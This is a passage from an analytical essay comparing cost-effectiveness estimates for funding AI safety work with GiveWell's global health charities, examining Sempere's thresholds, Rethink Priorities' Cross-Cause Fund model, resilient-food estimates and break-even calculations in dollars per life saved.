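Sempere prefers this method, or a direct estimate of outputs, to scoring projects on a checklist. A project with twice the points is not necessarily twice as good, and it could be worse if the checklist gives too little weight to what matters most.

**Quality-adjusted research years.** The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, commissioned models of training and outreach programs that measure benefits in years of research. A year counts for more if the researcher is more senior or more able, or if the topic is more relevant, with research on making AI models withstand deliberate attacks as the standard. The models estimate that a $5,200 social event at a machine learning conference produces 150 such years, or 29,000 per $1 million, while a much larger program called Atlas produces 4.7 per $1 million. This 6,000-fold difference is a reason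 for donors to check the inputs closely, including the important assumption about timing. The models value research 20% less for each year it is delayed, so one year of research now equals six years of research done eight years from now. If research instead became 20% more valuable each year, one year now would equal less than a quarter of a year done eight years from now. The unit also gives no value to the work of politicians or lobbyists, so it can't be used to compare a fellowship with a policy group.

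**Experiments on safety techniques.** Researchers can run a controlled experiment on a safety technique by training one copy of a model with it and another without it, sending both the same thousand requests, and counting the dangerous answers. If the count is 100 without the technique and 20 with it, the technique clearly works on that test. In one way this is better evidence than any trial of bed nets, because the two copies can be identical except for the technique.

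The modeler then has to estimate the chances that the test resembles the behavior that could cause a catastrophe, that the technique will still work on more capable models, that companies will use it, and that they wouldn't have found it anyway. If each chance is 30%, multiplying them leaves 0.8% of the measured effect. If each is 60%, 13% is left, which is 16 times as much. Both sets of guesses sound reasonable, and the experiment's results don't show which is more accurate.

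### Is there an AI safety GiveWell?

In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (September 2025) asked members of the Effective Altruism Forum whether anyone publishes cost-effectiveness analyses of AI safety charities. He wanted estimates, even rough ones, such as "$10 million to this group would lower extinction risk by 0.01% to 0.1%". That would be $1 million to $10 million per basis point, well below Sempere's median price for the field.

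Michael Dickens, who also commented on Hazem's career calculator, replied that there is no AI safety GiveWell. He thinks nobody could produce such a figure with anything like GiveWell's rigor. A rough version would need made-up inputs that readers would dispute, and changing them would radically change the result. He still thinks such estimates are underused and that people should put more work into quantifying their beliefs.

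Dickens's own example supports him. He linked to a quick model of AnimalHarmBench, a project meant to improve how AI systems treat animals, and warned that he had mostly made up the inputs. About two hours later, Artūrs Kaņepājs commented that the project had cost roughly $30,000, a tenth of what Dickens had assumed. At that cost, the project was ten times as cost-effective as Dickens had calculated. Kaņepājs could correct the estimate only because Dickens had published a specific number.

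Claire Zabel, who worked at GiveWell and later on AI safety at Open Philanthropy, thought the speed of the field was a large obstacle. A line of research can go in and out of fashion within a few years, and a group that works with one political party may lose most of its influence in an election. By contrast, she understood that one study GiveWell relies on took eight years from start to publication. She also doubted that enough small and medium-sized donors would act on the estimates to make them worth producing.

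Zabel is right that an eight-year trial would be little use to someone funding AI safety today. Her argument is weaker against rough estimates, which take days or weeks. GiveWell's numbers also go out of date. American aid cuts made its assumptions about other funders in Nigeria outdated within a year. A comparison of fellowship applicants could use cohorts that have already graduated, so it could take far less than eight years.

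Other participants in Trazzi's discussion gave more ordinary reasons. Austin, of the funding platform Manifund, said that AI safety is a small field where opinions travel by word of mouth, and that publishing criticism of people you know takes a thick skin. He added that large grantmakers such as Open Philanthropy and Longview have little to gain from publishing their analyses, since they will raise money either way. Manifund later published an analysis of people who make YouTube videos about AI safety, but Austin said in April 2026 that it was not preparing any others. The researcher Neel Nanda thought an estimate could be useful if it listed its assumptions first and then showed what an extra million dollars would achieve under them.

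A Longview employee said the organization uses cost-effectiveness estimates when it advises people who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety. A smaller donor who can't see those estimates has to rely on someone who has seen them.

### What an outside evaluator could check

In 2023, Giving What We Can, a nonprofit that recommends charities and funds, evaluated a fund that Longview ran for the public, with grants for AI safety, biosecurity and nuclear risk. *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023) describes the findings. Townsend and a colleague had about ten working days between them and spent only part of that time on the evaluation itself.

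They could check how Longview makes decisions. They read nearly the whole case for several grants, saw its private list of advisers, and found that it usually considered the arguments against a grant and asked whether someone else would fund it. For one older grant, Longview had written forecasts of what the recipient would achieve. Using public information, Townsend found that the recipient had met or exceeded those forecasts.

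They could not check most of the technical claims. For a grant they examined in some depth, Townsend could follow the reasoning and found no gap in it, but he had to trust Longview and its advisers on most of the key premises. He saw only indirect evidence that Longview coordinates with other funders, and only one project that it had considered thoroughly and then not funded. Longview made forecasts for only some grants, and checked them only when it renewed a grant. It had no standard measure of a grant's benefit and no fixed bar for funding.

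Townsend also could not reach a GiveWell-style verdict on whether an extra dollar would do more good in this fund or in the Long-Term Future Fund. Giving What We Can therefore recommended both and planned to split the money in its own fund for catastrophic risks equally between them. He notes that experts in this field often disagree about whether a grant does good or harm. An equal split is sensible when there is no evidence either way, but it does not show that the two funds are equally good.

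Giving What We Can had a conflict of interest in judging the fund. It had started the fund in 2022, asked Longview to run it and written the public reports on its grants, and both organizations belonged to the same legal entity. Townsend discloses all this. He also writes that Longview had considered arguments against grants internally, and he criticizes the public reports for leaving them out.

*GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* listed a second look at Longview Philanthropy's fund among Giving What We Can's next priorities. Longview has since decided to close the fund, after granting more than $3.5 million from over 2,000 donors. Longview's *Emerging Challenges Fund* explains that running a public fund well takes sustained attention, and that Longview is better suited to advising major donors. The decision is consistent with Zabel's and Austin's suggestions that public evaluation for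 smaller donors might not be worth the effort.

### GiveWell's judgments and theirs

GiveWell relies on judgment too, as a defender of the AI safety models could point out. Four judgments can change its estimate for nets in Uganda by a factor of four.

Removing the judgments from each model tests this reply. If GiveWell's estimate leaves out indirect deaths, income gains and additional benefits, nets in Uganda still avert a young child's death for about $9,100. Without the guess about how much risk the community has removed, Sempere's model contains only the number of people in the field, the years they have worked and what they cost. GiveWell uses judgment to adjust a measured effect, whereas the AI safety modeler has to use judgment to supply the effect itself.

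A measured effect also limits how wrong the adjustments can be. Nets can't prevent more than 100% of malaria cases, so their true effect can be at most 2.2 times the 45% reduction measured in the trials. Sempere's low and high estimates of the risk removed differ by a factor of 200, and no observation rules out either estimate.

The defender's reply is stronger for deworming, where GiveWell's estimate is mostly its starting guess. With the weights GiveWell used, a trial that found no gain in income would have lowered that guess only from 1% to about 0.96%. A donor who accepts the deworming estimate can't reject the AI safety models just because they contain guesses.

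Still, the deworming estimates of SoGive and GiveWell are within a factor of three of each other, partly because economists have measured the effects of many other health programs on income and so know roughly what size of gain is normal. AI safety modelers have no record of extinctions that earlier research prevented, and no comparable evidence for judging whether one researcher averts a hundredth of a microdoom or a hundred microdooms.

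## Rethink Priorities' models that rank bednets and AI safety together

Rethink Priorities has built two models that score global health and AI safety on the same scale. In a worked example from the newer model, where one point is a year of human life, $1 million for GiveWell's grants scores about 20,000 and the same sum for AI safety scores about 10^30. Under a different attitude to risk, the AI safety score becomes hugely negative, while GiveWell's barely changes.

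### The 2023 model

Rethink Priorities released its cross-cause cost-effectiveness model in 2023, in a series of posts that examined whether maximizing expected value requires putting existential risk ahead of everything else. The model was a Monte Carlo simulation that, by default, drew 150,000 samples and counted the effects of existential risk work for 1,000 years.

The time horizon matters because the lives at stake include everyone who would live before it. With a constant population of eight billion, those lives would add up to 8 trillion years of life over 1,000 years and 8 quadrillion over a million. Extending the horizon from 1,000 years to a million therefore makes the same cut in extinction risk look a thousand times as valuable. A commenter on *Rethink Priorities’ Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model* called 1,000 years extremely short for this kind of work.

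According to the same commenter, Rethink Priorities had said that work on existential risk dominates only after billions of samples. This is probably because most of that work's expected value comes from very rare outcomes. An outcome with a one-in-a-billion chance would turn up about once in every 6,700 default runs, so a user could easily get a ranking that left out the outcomes the average depends on.

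### How the current model works

In May 2026 Rethink Priorities (2026) launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and divides them among eight other funds. Two of these work on global health (GiveWell's All Grants Fund and the Lead Exposure Action Fund), three on animal welfare, one on AI (Longview's Frontier AI Fund), one on nuclear weapons and one on biosecurity. A new model sets each fund's share, and anyone can run it with their own assumptions through the Donor Compass, a free online quiz.

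Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, as it stood in November 2026, starts by estimating what each fund achieves. Researchers run thousands to millions of simulations for each fund, which produce a distribution of results in the fund's own units, such as years of human life or years of chicken suffering. The published figures are per $1 million and are split into six periods, from the first five years to everything after year 500.

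The user then defines one or more worldviews, which are sets of moral weights, attitudes to risk and views about the future, and gives each a probability, called its credence. Rethink Priorities used 14 worldviews at launch. Under each worldview, the model reduces every fund's distribution to one score.

Finally, the model allocates an assumed $200 million budget in $2 million steps. After each step it lowers the scores of the funds that received money, because a fund pays for its best opportunities first. The highest-scoring fund differs between worldviews, so each step also needs an aggregation method, a rule for combining the worldviews' scores or dividing the money among them. Rethink Priorities uses several such rules, gives each a credence, and averages the allocations they produce.

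The outline has stayed the same since the launch, but many of the settings have changed.

| Setting | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on each period | One discount factor | One factor for effects that fade, another for cluelessness |
| AI-related change | One discount for all funds outside AI safety | A separate multiplier for each fund |
| Distrust of extreme results | Part of the risk profile | A separate skeptical profile |
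| Animals | One weight per species | Probability that the species matters, and a weight if it does |
| Aggregation methods | Nine | Six |

"Cluelessness" here means that our best guesses about whether distant effects are good or bad may be arbitrary. Under the old version, a donor who believed this and a donor who cared less about future people had to use the same factor.

### GiveWell's fund and the AI fund, step by step

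Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* applies the model to several funds, using data from March 31, 2026. The first worldview counts only humans and is risk-neutral, so it scores a fund by its expected value. A year of life counts as 1, a year of disability averted as 0.8, and doubling one person's income for a year as 0.3. At these weights, saving a child with 65 years left is worth about 217 income doublings, nearly twice GiveWell's 116. Benefits in later periods count for less.

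The table shows the years of life that GiveWell's fund saves per $1 million.

| Period | Years of life saved | Weight | Weighted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 years | 11,706 | 1.00 | 11,706 |
| 5–10 years | 910 | 0.95 | 865 |
| 10–20 years | 325 | 0.85 | 276 |
| 20–100 years | 65 | 0.70 | 46 |
| 100–500 years | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| After 500 years | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| **Total** | **13,006** | | **about 12,900** |

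The unweighted total is consistent with GiveWell's estimates. At $5,000 per death averted, $1 million saves 200 people, and if each lives 65 more years, that adds 13,000 years of life. Rethink Priorities evidently counts all those years in the period when the program averts the deaths, since 200 people can live a total of only 1,000 years over the next five years. Including the benefits of reduced disability and higher incomes brings the fund's score to 20,024.

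The AI fund scores 1.10 × 10^30, almost all of it from the last period. Dividing by the weight of 0.10 gives about 10^31 years of life per $1 million. Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund* warns readers that they will see values in the thousands for global health and in the trillions or more for extinction risk, and says these are real differences in scale rather than errors.

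The estimate is so large because of the future it assumes. If $1 million averts one microdoom, that one-in-a-million change is worth 10^31 years of life only if the future contains about 10^37 of them. Eight billion people would take roughly 10^27 years to live that many years in total, so the estimate has to assume far larger populations than today's. Even if $1 million averted only a thousandth of a microdoom, the AI fund would still score more than 10^22 times as high as GiveWell's under the same assumed future.

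Staff say the model largely assumes a "time of perils", in which extinction risk is unusually high now but falls if humanity gets through. This makes preventing a catastrophe today very valuable, because the people saved are likely to have many generations of descendants. If the risk stayed high forever, humanity would probably die out later anyway, so preventing one catastrophe would be much less valuable. Staff acknowledge that the future may not follow this path and call the assumption a weakness of the model.

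### Giving the far future no weight

GiveWell's fund would match the other fund only if the weight on the last period, the far future, fell from 0.10 to about 2 × 10^-27. In practice, a risk-neutral donor chooses between giving the far future no weight and giving it some. When a commenter named Clara asked about this at the launch, Rethink Priorities confirmed that the allocation can be sensitive to any weight above zero.

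Five of the 14 launch worldviews, with 30% of the total credence, gave no weight to anything more than 100 years away. GiveWell's score stays the same under this limit because its fund has no effects beyond that point. The AI fund's score no longer includes the 10^31 years and depends on how much its grants lower the risk of extinction. With a constant population, the next century contains 800 billion years of life, so averting one microdoom would be worth at most 800,000 points. To match GiveWell's 20,024 points, the AI fund would need to avert about 0.025 microdooms per $1 million, or one basis point per $4 billion. People can argue over whether AI safety work achieves that, but when the far future counts, no plausible estimate of the work's effect changes the ranking.

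Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* gives other reasons for not spending everything on AI. One is that malaria nets help people who are suffering now. That may be a good reason to give a separate worldview some of the money, but it can't put GiveWell's fund ahead in the risk-neutral example, where a year of life in the next five years already counts ten times as much as one after year 500 and the AI fund still leads by a factor of more than 10^25.

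### Discounting the best results

The upside-skeptical profile works on a different part of the estimate. It keeps the far future but distrusts the best results in a fund's distribution. Every result up to the 97.5th percentile counts in full. Above that, a result at percentile *p* gets the weight

e^(−(ln 100 ÷ 1.5) × (*p* − 97.5))

A result at the 98th percentile keeps 22% of its weight, and one at the 99th keeps 1%. Results at or above the 99.9th percentile get no weight. The model then divides by the average weight, which is about 0.98. The next table shows how the profile affects five funds when all other settings stay the same.

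| Fund | Risk-neutral score | Upside-skeptical score |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio (biosecurity) | 1.12 × 10^31 | −5.18 × 10^29 |
| Longview's nuclear fund | 1.11 × 10^31 | −5.21 × 10^29 |
| Longview's AI fund | 1.10 × 10^30 | −2.71 × 10^31 |
| GiveWell's fund | 20,024 | 19,796 |
| Lead Exposure Action Fund | 18,689 | 16,994 |

GiveWell's score falls by about 1% because its best simulated results are not much better than its typical ones. The scores of all three funds for catastrophic risks turn negative, and the AI fund's score is far below the other two.

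A small chance of great harm is enough to produce the negative scores, because the upside-skeptical profile cuts the best results and keeps the worst in full. Rethink Priorities instead explains the scores by saying that the model treats the most likely outcome as slightly harmful. But a hypothetical project with a 1% chance of saving a million years of life, a 1% chance of losing 900,000, and otherwise no effect would score about −9,000 under this profile, even though its most likely outcome is no effect and its expected value is +1,000 years.

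The AI fund looks like a much larger version of this project. Its two scores imply that the best 2.5% of simulations add about 2.8 × 10^31 to the average and the others subtract about 2.7 × 10^31. The positive score in the first column is the difference between these amounts, and it would disappear if the best results were 4% less good. For biosecurity, the harm is only about a twentieth of the benefit.

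This narrow margin also makes the AI fund's risk-neutral score sensitive to random error. With 10,000 simulation runs, the random error in the average would be at least 1.7 × 10^30, which is larger than the score. A million runs could cut that error to a tenth. There is little reason to trust even the score's sign until the result is shown to be stable.

Other profiles give more weight to possible harm. One multiplies all harmful results by five, which would push the AI fund to −10^32 or lower. Another gives very large benefits less weight and very large harms more.

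### Combining the worldviews

A donor who is unsure about risk can give credence to both worldviews. In one Rethink Priorities example, a donor with $10 million gives 80% credence to the upside-skeptical worldview and 20% to the risk-neutral one. Credence-weighted aggregation assigns each worldview a share of the money equal to its credence, so GiveWell's fund gets $8 million and Sentinel Bio gets $2 million. Only the order of the funds within each worldview matters, so a score of 10^31 has no more effect than a score of 10.

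Another method, "Maximize Expected Choiceworthiness", averages each fund's scores across the worldviews, weighted by credence, and gives the whole step to the fund with the highest average. Here Sentinel Bio receives all $10 million. Its risk-neutral score is so large that a fifth of it still far exceeds GiveWell's 20,000, so the skeptical majority doesn't affect the result.

The same averaging gives the AI fund an average of about −2 × 10^31. That average would be positive only if the donor were more than 96% confident in the risk-neutral worldview. So a method that often favors work on extinction risk can also rule out AI safety completely, depending on how much harm the fund's simulations contain.

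Rethink Priorities favors bargaining methods, which treat the worldviews as delegates negotiating a split of the budget, because it wants to prevent one extreme view from determining the whole budget. That aim is reasonable, but under these methods the AI fund's share depends heavily on how much credence goes to the worldviews that rank it first, and much less on how good the work is.

None of the published examples gives the AI fund any money. A risk-neutral donor with $100 million gives $60 million to biosecurity and $40 million to nuclear weapons, because the two start with almost equal scores and have diminishing returns. The AI fund starts at a tenth of their level, so it would receive money only after both had lost about 90% of their effectiveness. Any money for AI in the real fund must therefore come from other worldviews or from data newer than the March set.

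### The 40% discount for AI-related change

Like Hazem's career calculator, the model accounts for the chance that advanced AI makes other good work matter less. At launch, it did this by taking 40% off the score of every fund outside AI safety.

Davis, of Rethink Priorities, said in the launch discussion that he arrived at the figure by informally asking several people who work on AI or on choosing between causes, including some at AI companies, and then using his own judgment. He called it an approximation without a rigorous model behind it, and hoped to replace it with a formal survey or a structured panel of experts.

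He also said that raising the discount to 90% would not move much more money to AI. Work on catastrophic risks as a whole would probably get less, because the discount also applied to biosecurity and nuclear weapons. The scores in the March example help explain this.

| Fund, risk-neutral | No discount | 40% off | 90% off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's fund | 20,024 | 12,014 | 2,002 |
| Sentinel Bio | 1.12 × 10^31 | 6.7 × 10^30 | 1.12 × 10^30 |
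| Longview's AI fund | 1.10 × 10^30 | 1.10 × 10^30 | 1.10 × 10^30 |

GiveWell's fund ranks below the AI fund in every column, but the upside-skeptical profile would reverse that order throughout. Biosecurity stays marginally ahead of AI even after losing 90% of its score. A discount changes the order only when two funds' scores are already close, which is rare for funds supporting different causes. The informal origin of the 40% figure therefore matters less than one might expect.

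By November, Rethink Priorities had replaced the single discount with a multiplier for each fund, and it models the chance of extinction separately. A multiplier can be above 1, for example if AI speeds up a fund's research. This is an improvement because AI could plausibly help some kinds of work and make others pointless. Davis had already suggested that biosecurity might need its own figure, since some of the ways AI could cause a disaster involve engineered diseases.

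### The split and the first grants

One reader who objected to the launch split said it gave 46% to animal welfare. Another said this was 2.5 times the share for human welfare, which implies about 18% for the two global health funds and leaves about 36% for AI, biosecurity and nuclear weapons together. The EA Animal Welfare Fund alone received 13%. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* expresses less confidence in how it divides the money among the three catastrophic risks, because that depends on very uncertain guesses about each one's share of the total danger.

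Animal welfare does well because its campaigns can help very large numbers of animals cheaply, and their effects are easier to observe than a change in extinction risk. The skeptical profile that greatly lowers the AI fund's estimated value has little effect on the estimates for these campaigns. Without the animal funds, GiveWell's share would presumably be much larger.

Webster reported in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the first round distributed more than $700,000, using the split then in force. If that was still the launch split, about $126,000 went to global health and $250,000 to the three catastrophic risks.

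The whole round was about $700,000, a third of one $2 million step, but the split assumes a budget of $200 million. Over a budget that large, diminishing returns shift money toward second and third choices, whereas a donor with $700,000 would normally fund only the first choice of each worldview. Rethink Priorities answers that each gift forms part of a "megadonor". This makes sense if the fund expects to grow or if other donors follow its advice. Until then, the fund probably spreads the money more widely than its own scores justify.

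The assumed budget can also make the recommended amount several times a recipient's current budget, so Rethink Priorities holds some money back. It aims to pay out the rest within eight weeks when the recipient has good opportunities available.

### Critics of the team and its settings

Nick Laing, a commenter on the launch post, worried that the team behind the model could bias its results without meaning to, because it involved perhaps hundreds of subjective choices. He had asked the AI model Claude to rank the team's interests, and concluded that half the members had been strong advocates for animal welfare and none had a special interest in global health.

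Davis replied that Laing had listed the wrong people. The project's leader, Carmen van Schoubroeck, began her career in effective altruism as a global health researcher, and specialists in each cause had commented on the assumptions. He agreed that no organization in the field is unbiased, including his own, and said his organization publishes its inputs for that reason. He asked Laing to name a specific choice that looked wrong. He also said he had heard people from each of the three causes complain that the team was too friendly to at least one of the others.

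Laing had taken the names from a team page on Rethink Priorities' website. Another commenter pointed out that the fund's own site links to that page, so his mistake was understandable. Davis is right that a bad input is better evidence of bias than a list of careers. But some of the most important inputs, such as the moral weight of a shrimp or the credence in cluelessness, have no known correct value, so it is fair to ask who chose them.

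The organization has also received grants or paid research work from the organizations behind seven of the eight funds it scores, all except Sentinel Bio. It discloses these ties and says it plays no part in those organizations' grantmaking and analyzes the funds independently. But it asks the funds for data, and their managers help estimate how fast returns diminish. Laing noted that Davis had been a manager of the EA Animal Welfare Fund, which Davis confirmed.

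Another critic, a commenter named Vasco, asked why the model includes effects more than 500 years away but leaves out soil animals, although he estimates that cage-free campaigns affect ants and termites far more than hens. Staff answered that the direction of the effect on soil animals is unknown, while people who study catastrophic risks broadly agree that reducing them is good. This reply is weaker for the AI fund than for the others because, even if everyone agrees that extinction is bad, the fund's own simulations show that the grants are about equally likely to raise or lower the risk.

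Rethink Priorities concedes that its 97.5th-percentile threshold is a judgment call and that another threshold would have changed the results. In the invented project above, the large benefit has a 1% chance. If the discount began at the 99.5th percentile, about half of the benefit would count, and the score would rise from −9,000 to around −4,000 or better. At the 99.9th percentile, most of the benefit would count, and the score would be close to zero.

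Publishing the inputs has already exposed one mistake. In the comments on Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund*, Vasco asked how the team had estimated that a cage-free campaign helps 3.6 to 22 hens per dollar. The 22 was a typo for 29. The team also acknowledged that the best available estimates were for the average effect of past spending, although the fund promises to send money where the next dollar does the most good. It had cut the estimate from one of its two sources by 70% as a rough guess at the difference.

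A sensitivity analysis would show how much each of these choices changes the final split. Rethink Priorities said at launch that it would release a detailed one soon, and was still working on it in November.

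## Dollars per life: the ranges compared

A donor who counts only people now alive can set aside Rethink Priorities' scores of 10^31 and compare AI safety with GiveWell's programs in dollars per life saved. In nearly every published estimate, AI safety costs less per life, often by a factor of a hundred or more. But the estimates differ by a factor of nearly 500,000, and in the most pessimistic one AI safety costs 20 times as much per life as GiveWell's programs.

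### GiveWell's current cost per life

GiveWell publishes the average cost of saving a life through each of its four top charities, covering its grants from 2022 to 2024 and rounded up to the nearest $500. The averages are $3,500 for vitamin A, $4,000 for preventive malaria medicine, $4,500 for payments for vaccination and $5,500 for mosquito nets.

Costs vary at least as much between places. In March 2024 GiveWell funded the same malaria medicine at about $3,500 per life saved in Borno, Nigeria, and about $6,500 in Togo. A full course cost $6 per child in Borno and $12 in Togo, which is enough to explain the gap. GiveWell's estimates for nets ranged from $3,000 to $8,000 per life saved across the places it supported in 2023.

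The largest grant so far, $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), works out to about $4,100 per death averted. GiveWell's best guess is that the grant is 16 times as cost-effective as the benchmark, with a 25th percentile of 5.4 and a 75th of 20.8. If the mix of benefits stays the same, that is a range of about $3,200 to $12,200 per death averted. GiveWell made the grant even though the 25th percentile is just below its funding bar of 6, because it thinks most plausible cases clear the bar.

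The comparisons below use $5,000 as a round figure for GiveWell.

### From basis points to lives

With 8.2 billion people alive, lowering the risk of extinction by one basis point saves 820,000 lives in expectation (8.2 billion × 0.0001). Dividing a price per basis point by 820,000 gives a price per life. The table shows the results for Sempere's three thresholds and for some older figures he collected, including answers from two Effective Altruism Forum users, Linch and Khorton.

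| Figure | Price per basis point | Price per expected life |
|---|---|---|
| Sempere's ambitious threshold (median) | $4.21 million | $5 |
| Sempere's model of technical AI safety (median) | $26.7 million | $33 |
| Linch, from a gut feeling about available grants | $100 million–$1 billion | $120–$1,200 |
| Sempere's weakest threshold (median) | $3.16 billion | $3,900 |
| Khorton, from the cost of saving lives today | $3.5 billion | $4,300 |
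| Open Philanthropy, as quoted by Cotra | $20 billion | $24,400 |

The second row is the only estimate of what AI safety work has cost. The others are prices that someone would be willing to pay. Khorton's price was based on the cost of saving people now alive, so converting it back gives a figure close to GiveWell's cost per life.

Sempere derived his weakest threshold from the largest effort humanity could mount, without reference to GiveWell, yet it is close to the cost of saving a life with bednets. A project that barely passes this threshold is therefore about as cost-effective as bednets, counting only people alive today. But the threshold is very uncertain. His range of $400 million to $23 billion per basis point converts to $490 to $28,000 per life.

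The choice between mean and median matters more. Sempere's mean of $93.8 billion per basis point, inflated by a few extreme draws, converts to $114,000 per life. A reader who used the mean instead of the median would rank AI safety far below bed nets.

Sempere also quotes the default inputs of Rethink Priorities' 2023 model as a 0.6% reduction in existential risk for $8 billion to $20 billion, and gives the cost as $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. These figures don't agree. If the 0.6% means percentage points, it is 60 basis points, and each basis point costs $133 million to $333 million. That is $160 to $410 per life, rather than the $2 to $5 implied by the quoted cost per basis point.

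### AI safety against emergency food

*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) directly estimates the cost per life saved by AI safety at $16 to $12,000, assuming that an AI catastrophe would kill nine billion people. It compares AI safety with preparing "resilient foods" such as mushrooms, seaweed and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. These need little or no sunlight, so people could live on them if smoke from a nuclear war or ash from a volcano blocked the sun for years.

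Their AI model follows the same formula as the others. These are its average inputs.

| Step | Average |
|---|---|
| Risk of an existential catastrophe from AI | 5.4% |
| Share of the risk removed by doubling the research | 3% |
| Researchers the field would have anyway | 500 |
| Effect of the first added researcher, relative to the average of the next 500 | × 1.4 |
| Researchers the field eventually gains for each one added | 2.3 |
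| Cost of one researcher's career | $6 million |

The 5.4% combines two methods. One multiplies a 16% total existential risk over the next century by AI's 26% share of it, and the other estimates the AI risk directly at 8%. The first gets two thirds of the weight.

Multiplying the averages gives about 10 microdooms per career, or 94,000 lives out of nine billion, at $64 each. One input is generous to AI safety, as the paper acknowledges: it counts the work of the 1.3 extra researchers but not their pay. (The paper's results table, converted to lives in the same way, implies a somewhat lower range of about $11 to $5,600.)

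Resilient foods look cheaper still, at $0.20 to $400 per life, even counting only disasters that cut world food production by about a tenth. By the paper's figures, preparation costs about $80 million and stays useful for 20 years. Such a disaster has a 3% chance of happening each year and would kill 500 million people, which makes 300 million expected deaths over the 20 years. A plan that prevented only one in ten of them would cost under $3 per life.

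The paper's main comparison, which covers the long-term future, also favors resilient foods. In the version based on a survey of risk researchers, the next dollar spent on resilient foods does 400 times as much good as one spent on AI safety, with 98% confidence. After $100 million of spending, the advantage falls to six times and the confidence to 84%. A second version, with inputs chosen by Sandberg, gives similar results.

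The survey is weak support for this. Of the 32 researchers invited, eight replied, two of whom had co-written the paper. Four of the responses came from affiliates of the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, the nonprofit that promotes resilient foods. The two versions also differ sharply on the smaller food disasters. Survey respondents estimated, on average, that one would destroy 13% of humanity's long-term potential, while Sandberg estimated 0.03%.

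Still, the paper shows that a very low cost per life is not unique to AI safety. Almost any inexpensive project against a disaster that could kill hundreds of millions of people will look cheaper per life saved than nets if its authors believe it has even a modest effect.

### The published figures side by side

The next table compares all these estimates in dollars per life, with 8.2 billion people at stake. Several of the AI safety estimates include an effect per researcher but no cost, so the table uses an assumed cost of $100,000 per year of work, and an assumed five years of work for the 2023 microdoom estimates.

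| Estimate | Main inputs | Dollars per life | What the range describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell, top charities (2025) | Grants from 2022 to 2024 | $3,500–$5,500 | Differences between programs |
| GiveWell, nets (2023) | Trials, surveys, judgment | $3,000–$8,000 | Differences between places |
| GiveWell, nets in the DRC (2026) | The same, with newer surveys | $4,100 ($3,200–$12,200) | Middle 50% of GiveWell's uncertainty |
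| Denkenberger and colleagues (2022), AI safety | 5.4% risk; doubling research removes 3% of it | $70 ($18–$13,000) | Simulation, apparently 5th to 95th percentile |
| Sempere (2026), AI safety | 300–10,000 people have removed 0.01–2% | $33 ($2–$1,500) | Simulation of his own guesses |
| Hazem's career calculator (2026) | 0.75% or 25% risk; 5% removed per doubling | $1,100 or $34 | Two values of one input |
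| Microdoom estimates (2023) | 10, 49 or 286 microdooms per researcher | $6, $1.20 or $0.20 | Three models |
| Life-year estimates (2026) | One life or 25,000 lives per year of work | $100,000 or $4 | Low and middle guesses |
| Denkenberger and colleagues (2022), resilient foods | 10% food shortfalls only | $0.20–$400 | Range from an earlier study |

"Present life" is a loose label for some of these estimates. Denkenberger and colleagues consider the risk over a century, and many people alive today will have died of other causes before a catastrophe in, say, 2090. Most of the victims would be people not yet born. A donor who cares only about people now living should count fewer than 8.2 billion lives for any risk that far off.

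### What a day of delay is worth

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum uses GiveWell's cost per life saved to estimate how much it would be worth paying to delay advanced AI. It assumes that GiveWell could save 30,000 lives with another $300 million, at $10,000 per life or roughly $0.50 per day of life. If advanced AI has a 10% chance of killing ten billion people, a one-day delay adds an expected billion days of life. At $0.50 each, those days are worth about $500 million. With 8.2 billion people and $5,000 per life, the delay would be worth about $200 million.

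This is the value of a delay, and the post doesn't estimate what a delay would cost. A commenter pointed out that nobody has a project ready that turns $500 million into a day's delay, and suspected that some efforts could buy a day for much less but couldn't absorb money the way a bed net charity can. The commenter also compared the $0.50 to a market price. It is low because there are still cheap ways to save lives, and if there were many ways to buy delay at that price, they would use up the available money and the price would rise.

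Delay also has a downside if AI would have gone well, because everyone then waits a day longer for its benefits. With a 90% chance of a good outcome, this loss equals the gain from delay if advanced AI would make the average day of life 11% better (0.9 × 11% is about 10%), so the arithmetic doesn't support the author's view that the loss is negligible compared with the risk of dying. But the day might also give researchers time to make AI safer, as the author suggests. If it lowered the risk by five microdooms, that alone would be worth as much as the extra day of life.

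A post written for policymakers uses a far higher figure, the roughly $10 million at which American agencies value a statistical life. Counting only the 330 million Americans, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would be worth $3.3 billion. At GiveWell's $5,000 per life, the same reduction is worth $41 million for the whole world. The first estimate is 80 times larger because it is based on what Americans will pay to avoid a risk to themselves, while GiveWell's figure is based on how cheaply a donor can save a stranger.

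### The break-even point

At $5,000 per life, $1 million given to GiveWell's programs saves 200 people. An AI safety grant of the same size matches this if it lowers the risk of extinction by 200 ÷ 8.2 billion, or about 1 in 41 million. The grant would have to lower the risk by 1 in 29 million at Borno's $3,500 per life, and by 1 in 66 million at $8,000 per life. To match the $276 million grant in the DRC, a funder would need to lower the risk by about eight in a million, or eight microdooms.

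By Sempere's median, $1 million lowers the risk by about 1 in 270,000, some 150 times the required 1 in 41 million. But people have no experience of probabilities this small, so feeling that a grant must achieve at least a 1 in 41 million reduction is not evidence that it does.

No available evidence could settle the matter either. If the risk is 10%, a grant at the break-even point lowers it to 9.9999976%. The median estimate among AI researchers rose by five percentage points between two surveys, two million times the size of that reduction. The imaginary trial with many copies of the world would now need about 2.4 quadrillion worlds in each group to detect the effect.

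There will be only one outcome to learn from. If humanity survives, a donor should raise the odds that the grant worked by only about 27 parts in a billion, because survival was only slightly more likely with a successful grant than with a useless one. If humanity doesn't survive, nobody will be left to revise the estimate. With only one outcome, a skeptic also can't show that a grant reduced the risk by less than 1 in 41 million, or that it didn't raise the risk by that amount.

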